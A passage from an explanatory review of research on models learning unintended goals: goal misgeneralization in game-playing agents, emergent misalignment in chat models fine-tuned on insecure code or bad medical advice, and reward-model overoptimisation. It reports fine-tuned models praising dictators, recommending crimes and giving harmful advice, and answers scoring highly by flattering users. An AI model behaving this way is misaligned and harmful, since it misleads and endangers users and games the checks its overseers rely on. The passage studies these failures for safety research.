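Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts at their median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

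Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy. The objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that such trends depend on how one measures coherence also applies here.

In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They say their method needs tasks with clear right answers, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. For example, a model that answers exam questions erratically might still pursue a goal consistently.

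Hägele and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the bias they measured can include errors that another training run would avoid. BERT is an extreme example. Each fine-tuned model always gives the same answer to the same pair of sentences, so its error-incoherence would be 0, and all its mistakes about swapped subjects and objects and about passives would count as bias. McCoy and colleagues had to train the model again to find that other runs avoided many of the mistakes about swapped subjects and objects but almost none of those about passives.

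Someone with only one model can still average its answers or take a vote among them, but Hägele and colleagues note that this may be impractical when the model takes irreversible actions.

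## Game-playing agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent that relies on a shortcut may carry out a long and skilful series of actions towards the wrong outcome, rather than just giving a wrong label as a classifier would. Game-playing agents usually learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent earns a numerical reward for certain outcomes and training adjusts its network so that it earns more. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when such an agent stays competent off-distribution but pursues something other than the intended goal. This can happen even if the reward was correct throughout training.

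Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published what they believe were the first experiments to show agents learning the wrong goal. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrate why the difference matters. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it learned to follow an expert bot that took the right route. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points, so it did worse than if it had stood still.

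Koch and colleagues say that an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would get it to do so. Neither paper assumes that the network explicitly represents a goal.

### A coin at the end of every level

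In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind. Getting the coin and getting to the end earn the same reward in every level, so the task is underspecified. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

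Koch and colleagues don't report how many agents they trained or how each one behaved. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 seeds and a different training algorithm, and again the agents typically ran past the coin. They published only the average over seeds. The agents' average reward was nearly the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they got the coin only when it happened to be in their way. If several of the 10 had learned to go after the coin, making it invisible should have lowered the average noticeably, though a single exception might not have shown up.

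In another experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues, agents trained on short games kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. The researchers trained 10 agents for each game length and discarded the best and the worst before averaging. This makes the average steadier but removes the runs most likely to show whether the failure depends on the seed.

Agents that all run past the coin may still have learned different goals. Koch and colleagues trained agents with two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned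 to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

These two parts came from the same training run and shared most of their network. Separate runs could differ in the same way, with some agents heading for the wall and others just heading right. Moving the coin would not reveal the difference, because both kinds of agent would run past the coin.

### How many counterexamples it takes

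Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The agents ignored the coin less often as this percentage rose. Shah, Varma and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. A few counterexamples seem to have been enough to overcome the preference for running right. Koch and colleagues attribute this preference to a form of simplicity bias, since "keep moving right" is a very simple rule for choosing actions.

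Some other games need more counterexamples than CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) read the CoinRun result as showing that counterexamples in 2% of levels are enough, and tested three small grid games. In one, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, agents went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless it was somewhere else in at least about 10% of training levels. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while a game with cheese on a dish needed only 1%.

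They also proved why rare counterexamples may not help. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these. If $V$ is average reward in training, then

$$V(\text{best agent}) - V(\text{proxy agent}) \le \alpha.$$

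Training never finds exactly the best agent. If it can stop at any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at the proxy agent. The proof shows only that this is possible, and whether it happens depends on the inductive bias.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues train more often on levels where the current agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent with the wrong goal does worst where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so training concentrates on those levels. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training, apparently because its estimate of the best possible reward was wrong.

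The method needs a correct reward on the levels where the goals conflict. Methods that learn several candidate goals are designed to need less reward information. For example, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports success with an agent that continued training on levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward information on those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report averages over seeds, with standard errors. An average halfway between success and failure could mean that every agent finds the cheese half the time, or that half the agents always find it and the rest never do. Failure would depend on the seed only in the second case, and distinguishing the two cases requires results for individual agents.

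### A yellow line or a yellow gem

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) does give results for individual agents. It builds on another experiment by Koch and colleagues, in which an agent learned to reach a yellow object in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow object of a different shape and a red object of the original shape, the agent nearly always chose the yellow one.

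This was weaker evidence of a preference for colour than it seemed. In the version that Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then chose between a red line and a yellow gem. The game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible. This also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents.

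The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and measured its competence by the number of steps it took to reach an object. A trained agent typically needed 4 steps, while one that moved at random needed 96. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

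| Choice offered | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line and others preferred the gem |
| Blue line or yellow gem | All preferred the gem, but some became much slower |

A developer who ran only the first test would probably conclude that training reliably produces agents that follow colour. The second test, on the same 100 agents, would suggest that the seed determines whether an agent follows colour or shape. If the intended goal was a line, choosing the gem over a blue line is a failure shared across runs, while choosing it over a green line is a failure that varies with the seed.

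### What the agents could see

The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called *channels*, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together with no blue. On a black background, where all three channels are zero, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
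| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

In training, an agent could find the yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that uses only green can't see a red line, so when offered a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem. When offered a green line and the gem, it sees both in the same channel and can choose the line, whose shape is familiar. An agent that uses only red does the opposite. Neither agent can see a blue line, so both choose the gem, and this test doesn't show that they rely on different channels.

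Under this explanation, red and green lines should give similar results, but the first 100 agents responded to them quite differently. Those agents had trained in mazes with textured backgrounds, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the textures were unevenly distributed across the three channels. They suspected that this made an object easier to detect in some channels than in others. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two colors were much more alike. Changing the background changed which goals the runs were likely to learn, although the task and the reward were the same.

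They then offered the new agents a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second. Some of the remaining variance may reflect shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about lines as well as about green.

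Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel is useful. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the training goal in the red channel, so every agent should have chosen it. Only about half did, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain why.

Another test of the same agents may offer a clue. Given a choice between a red line and a green or blue one, some agents chose red more than 80% of the time. An agent that ignored the other line would step on it by accident about 20% of the time, so these agents seem to have been avoiding it, perhaps as if it were a wall. Agents that avoid anything bright in the green channel would avoid a yellow line too. If this guess is right, a channel that carried no information about the goal in training can still affect behaviour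 later.

### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, so there were more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent, which they call Agent-439 after its seed, remained highly competent while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. An agent that relied on the blue channel alone would behave this way, because yellow contains no blue and the line would be invisible to it, but they don't establish what Agent-439 had learned.

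If such an agent appears once in every 512 runs, the chance that $n$ runs include at least one is

$$1 - \left(\frac{511}{512}\right)^n.$$

| Training runs | Chance of at least one such agent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 9.3% |
| 500 | 62% |

It would take 1,533 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure this rare. Most of the experiments that retrain a model use between 5 and 100 runs, so they would usually miss it.

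The true rate is very uncertain, because a single case in 512 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched 22 measurements of each agent for anything unusual, so it isn't surprising that they found something. A developer would also want to know about other kinds of odd behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list eight more unusual agents among the 512, excluding one that they attribute to statistical noise. One of the eight did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Others were harmless, such as an agent that was competent in every test and had no colour preference. Including the first case, nine of the 512 runs were unusual in some way, or about 1 in 57. At that rate, 50 runs would have a 59% chance of including at least one.

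Checking whether a particular agent is an outlier takes far fewer runs than finding one. If a developer had trained Agent-439, a second run would almost certainly produce an agent with a different preference. The two agents would disagree when offered a white gem and a yellow line, but the developer would have to think of testing them on that pair.

### Beyond small mazes

The 1-in-512 figure is weak evidence of how often large models learn unusual goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that real pictures rarely contain pure colours, and that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything that generalises meaningfully. They expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape. Still, the maze shows that a test can mislead when it uses categories that matter to people. They set out to compare colour with shape, but much of the difference between agents came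 from which channel they used.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, and shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Their pictures were larger, with about 16 pixels across each square of the maze, compared with 2 or 3 in the largest mazes of the original experiment, which could have made shapes easier to learn. But shapes were also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, so picture size is probably not the whole explanation.

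Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of them new to it. To see whether its choices were coherent, they gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents mostly had consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this.

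After training on the second goal, agents still valued the first goal's colour and shape, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences. These agents had different training histories, so the differences between them are not run-specific failures, but they show that a goal can depend on more than the final stage of training.

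Brown and Young used only one seed for each training history, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this. That is reasonable for broad patterns, such as the influence of shape, but less convincing for any single agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents all had the same training goal but differed in whether they preferred a green line, so if they had trained only one agent, they could have found either preference.

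## Chat models fine-tuned on narrow bad examples

A chat model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when the question had nothing to do with code.

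The code alone doesn't explain the broad misalignment. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of it disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

Researchers usually measure the effect by having another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 for alignment. The original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the figure was 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide, since nobody chose those questions for their results.

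### Bad at medicine or bad in general

The fine-tuning examples show the assistant behaving badly in one domain and don't cover any others. A model could fit them by behaving badly only in that domain (the narrow solution) or everywhere (the general solution). Held-out examples from the same domain would not distinguish the two.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied why training favours the general solution in a forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, and later in a paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

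Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine was surprisingly hard. Soligo and colleagues tried mixing good advice from other domains into the training data, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When the share was a twelfth, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

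They succeeded by penalising any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine. In outline, training minimised

$$L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad medical advice, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's on examples from other domains. GPT-4o wrote those examples by turning each medical question, with its good and bad answers, into a similar one about a subject such as finance. The best models trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

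With a smaller $\lambda$, some models also gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the general solution and were suppressing it. Scaling up did not have this effect on models trained with a larger $\lambda$, and the researchers compared those models with ordinary fine-tunings.

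They trained each solution in three forms. One was a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the network's internal activity at one layer. The other two were *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while leaving the original network alone. Three tests all favoured the general solution:

- For efficiency, they scaled each solution to different sizes and measured its loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller change to the model to do so.
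- For stability, they replaced the learned numbers $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y$, where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. If $y$ is as long as $x$, this turns the solution away from its original direction without changing its size. For any given $\epsilon$, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
- They also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The models returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

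Unlike the colour and shape rules, the general and narrow solutions don't fit the data quite equally well. The general solution has a lower loss on the medical data, which may be part of why training favours it. But the gap in loss might also arise because Soligo and colleagues trained only small additions to the model. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the question, so it can't easily follow a rule like "only if this is medical". An adapter can respond to the question, but theirs acted at just one of 48 layers. Less restricted fine-tuning might find a narrow solution that fits as well as the general one.

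It's not obvious why being bad in general should help a model give bad medical advice. In the comments on the post, a member of the team suggests that occasional failures to recognise a medical question add heavily to the narrow solution's loss. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.6, for a loss of $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. The narrow model gives 0.9 to nine answers in ten, but misses the medical context of the tenth and gives it 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at 0.81, but so is its loss, at $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 4.605$, or about 0.56. A commenter objects that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat any doubtful case as medical without becoming evil about everything else. That seems right, so the suggestion needs evidence that such failures occur.

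Owain Evans, who worked with Betley on the original study, offers another explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He thinks fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. An assistant that is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else would be an odd character that hardly appears in pretraining text, whereas generally bad characters are common. The general solution would then be more probable even before fine-tuning. Evans says that nobody has a full explanation yet.

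### Degrees of generality

Models can also learn something between the two solutions. Evans describes fine-tuning a model on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained a harmful ingredient. Afterwards, the model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked about making money in the maritime industry.

Even when the fine-tuning data contains no good examples, the misalignment is weaker on questions less like that data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on a new question and its average activity on the fine-tuning questions. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers found no such consistent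 pattern when they instead prompted models to act evil. They take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character.

The two solutions may also appear at different times. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In the runs that became broadly misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last copy that showed no statistically significant broad misalignment. They recommend stopping training at that point, though a difference too small to reach significance could still matter. Stopping early worked much less well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the task and no model could learn 90% of the task before becoming misaligned.

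Changing the learning-rate schedule did not help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate to push training towards a different solution. They found no run that was clearly better aligned than another at the same or lower training loss. This suggests that the general solution is fairly robust to the schedule, at least for this model and dataset.

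### Do separate fine-tunings change the same thing?

Two broadly misaligned models could have changed in different ways internally. To compare them, researchers record each network's *activations*, the numbers its units compute, during misaligned and aligned answers. Subtracting one average from the other gives a list of several thousand numbers, which they treat as a direction. They compare directions $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

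$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

In a 2025 paper on convergent representations, Soligo and colleagues found similarities mostly above 0.8 between models fine-tuned on different datasets. Nadaf also found that activations had shifted in nearly the same direction in three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The shifts scored 0.90 on a measure of sharing, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

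Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on each of the same three subjects. In each of the three resulting models, they ranked the 368 eligible *attention heads*, the parts that move information between words, by how strongly each head pushed the model in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, while the number expected by chance is about 0.001.

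Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions cut the share of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. This is good evidence that the heads matter, although it comes from only nine questions. The three rankings are less independent than they look, because Haseeb and Tahir estimated all three directions from the same answers, written by the medical model.

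Hunter argued against a common direction in a draft posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. Hunter compared six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found three groups: two medical models, a finance model with a sports model, and a model trained on profanity with one trained on malicious answers. Similarity was high within each group but near zero or negative between groups. The average directions of the medical group and the profanity group were 100.2° apart.

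Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the conflict. They rewrote some of the datasets from advice into code with the same content, and found that the format had a large effect on the direction.

| Base model | Fine-tuning data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice, from two research groups | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Financial and sports advice | 0.75 |
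| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical group and profanity group | −0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The Llama figures are Hunter's, and the rest are averages over layers from Li and colleagues. Most of the high similarities are between datasets in which the assistant gives advice or chats. The difference also affects how a direction can be used. When Li and colleagues removed the medical Olmo model's own misaligned direction from its activations, misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

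Data format can't explain all of Hunter's results. The medical, financial and sports models came from one research team and were all trained on advice, but Hunter put the medical model in a separate group. Li and colleagues found high similarity between medicine and finance in Olmo, and Nadaf found it across all three subjects in Qwen. The remaining explanations are the base model, which is smaller in Hunter's case, and the method of extracting the directions. Nobody seems to have applied one method to the same datasets across all these base models.

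Hunter's draft has other weaknesses. Hunter claims in the introduction that a dominant shared component explains 60–80% of the similarity structure, but argues in the results section that there is no shared core. Hunter trained both models in the profanity group, so their separation from the others could come from the training procedure. Steering with Hunter's vectors was 57–64% effective on the other group's models, which is surprising if the mechanisms are independent. Steering Hunter's models with the other group's vectors was only 12–15% effective.

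Without a control like Nadaf's random adapters, it is also hard to say whether the reported 5.6% overlap between the medical and profanity groups means anything. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would share about 0.05% of its squared length with the plane through two others, so the reported overlap is about a hundred times what chance would predict. But that calculation assumes activations are spread evenly over all dimensions, which real ones are not, and even Nadaf's random adapters overlapped far more than chance would predict.

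Fine-tuning one model on different kinds of bad advice probably produces much the same internal change, while fine-tuning it on code or profanity may produce a different one. Even if these changes lie along different directions, they may depend on some of the same weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that when weights identified from one harmful domain were removed before any fine-tuning, fine-tuning on other harmful domains caused less misalignment.

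### What the runs inherit

The models in each comparison started from the same pretrained network, so they may agree because they inherited the same structure. Nadaf tested this by looking for the structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped heavily.

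Nadaf then blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the intended bad advice, so the experiment does not separate the general solution from the narrow one. It is also one researcher's work on a single model.

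A structure that exists before fine-tuning would explain why separate runs change in the same direction. The runs could still differ in how far they move in that direction.

### How much the strength varies

Schreiber and Goldstein provide some of the best evidence on larger models and on individual seeds. They fine-tuned separate versions of 12 open models, with up to 671 billion weights, on insecure and secure code, nearly always with two seeds. Each model completed 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how far the insecure version scored below the secure one, with an asterisk marking statistically significant differences.

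| Model | One seed | Another seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion weights) | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven showed no significant broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the last three models in the table as inconsistent because the effect was significant with only one of the two seeds. That description overstates the evidence that the seeds differ. Based on the reported p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, two runs with the same true effect would differ by at least 0.95 points about half the time. The seed may well affect the strength of emergent misalignment, but two runs per model are too few to measure how much.

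The same caution applies to their finding that larger models are more susceptible, because the kind of data seems to matter at least as much as size. Insecure code consistently misaligned only the two largest chat models in the set, but fine-tuning on medical advice misaligned all 12. Llama-3.3-70B showed no broad misalignment from insecure code, yet *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-weight models gave misaligned answers 27–35% of the time on a broader set of questions.

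Attempts to reproduce the same experiment can also give different results. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found 7.5% misaligned answers on the eight original questions, compared with the 20% that Betley and colleagues reported. Training on secure code produced only 0.2%, so the effect was real but much weaker. Nadaf's runs produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the version framed as educational, the reverse of the original pattern.

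A developer looking for differences between runs would need many answers from each. If two models each give misaligned answers 20% of the time, independently, then comparing one answer from each will show a difference 32% of the time, even if the models have learned the same thing. If one model gives misaligned answers 5% of the time and another 20%, the difference will show up only in averages over many answers.

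Emergent misalignment has appeared in separately pretrained models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, so the tendency is not specific to one pretraining run. It is harder to tell whether these models also share an internal direction, because the same position in two networks' activations can represent different things.

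## Reward models trained on the same human preferences

A developer fits a reward model to people's judgments of some answers, then uses it to score answers that nobody has judged. This is the closest thing to value extrapolation that researchers have measured, but it is an easier case because the new answers are ordinary text that people can still read and check.

### From comparisons to scores

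Raters read a prompt $x$ with two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and say which is better. Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which has the same form as the formula Brown and Young used for their agents' choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, the probability that a rater prefers $y_2$ is

$$P(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

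Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%.

Developers can use these scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, a chat model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chat model itself so as to maximise

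$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started as, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for drifting away from that starting point.

Both methods search for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that the reward model badly overrates. The quirk would barely affect the results of a test on ordinary answers. When the highest-scoring answer is chosen from 64, the chance that at least one of them has the quirk is about 6%. When it is chosen from 1,000, the chance is about 63%. Reinforcement learning can train the chat model to produce the quirk in every answer. At some point the score may keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

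### Five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how far equally accurate reward models diverge under this kind of search. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The pretraining seed set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

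Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies. The third used labels instead of comparisons, and the reward model judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. On held-out data, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4%, 69.2% and 91.3% accuracy on the three tasks, with standard deviations of at most 0.8 points.

The researchers used one reward model to pick the best of $n$ Reddit summaries and had the others score its picks. These are the average scores for the largest models:

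| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model chose from 64 summaries, the improvement was 2.21 points by its own scoring. The improvement was 89% as large when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when scored by models from other pretraining runs. The true improvement could be even smaller, because an error shared by all 25 models would raise all their scores and not show up in this comparison.

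The largest models also often disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. Two with different pretraining picked the same one only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two with the same pretraining. Some of these disagreements probably don't matter, since the two best summaries may be about equally good. But reinforcement learning also lowered the correlation between the models' rankings, most of all when the penalty on drifting was small.

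### Three ways to combine the scores

If reward models disagree about an answer, a developer can combine their scores in a way that makes the answer less attractive. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for an ensemble with scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

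The first is the mean, the second is the lowest score, and the third is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. This $\lambda$ is separate from the penalty on drifting. Eisenstein and colleagues used a variant of the third rule that subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance, and also tried the median.

In a hypothetical example, five reward models score three answers to the same question. The first is sound. The second is poor, and the models disagree about it. The third is equally poor, but all five overrate it, perhaps because it flatters the user. The last column uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

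| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 6, 5, 6, 7, 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Disputed | 2 | 10, 2, 3, 9, 1 | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| Overrated by all | 2 | 8, 9, 8, 7, 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.8 |

A developer with only the first reward model would choose the disputed answer. Every rule ranks that answer last, which is an improvement, but also ranks the flattering answer first.

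No choice of $\lambda$ would fix this. If all the models overrate an answer by the same amount $b$, the mean and the minimum both rise by $b$ and the variance doesn't change, so all three combined scores rise by $b$.

The rules do treat disputed answers differently. If the first model had given the disputed answer a 20, the answer's mean score would have been 7, enough to beat the sound answer, while its minimum would still have been 1. But the minimum can reject an excellent answer because one model scores it too low.

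Taking the minimum or the variance across models also requires their scores to have a common zero. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to all of one model's scores for a prompt changes none of its predictions. But that model would then almost never give the lowest score, and the variance would be large for every answer. To correct for this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

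### How much ensembles helped

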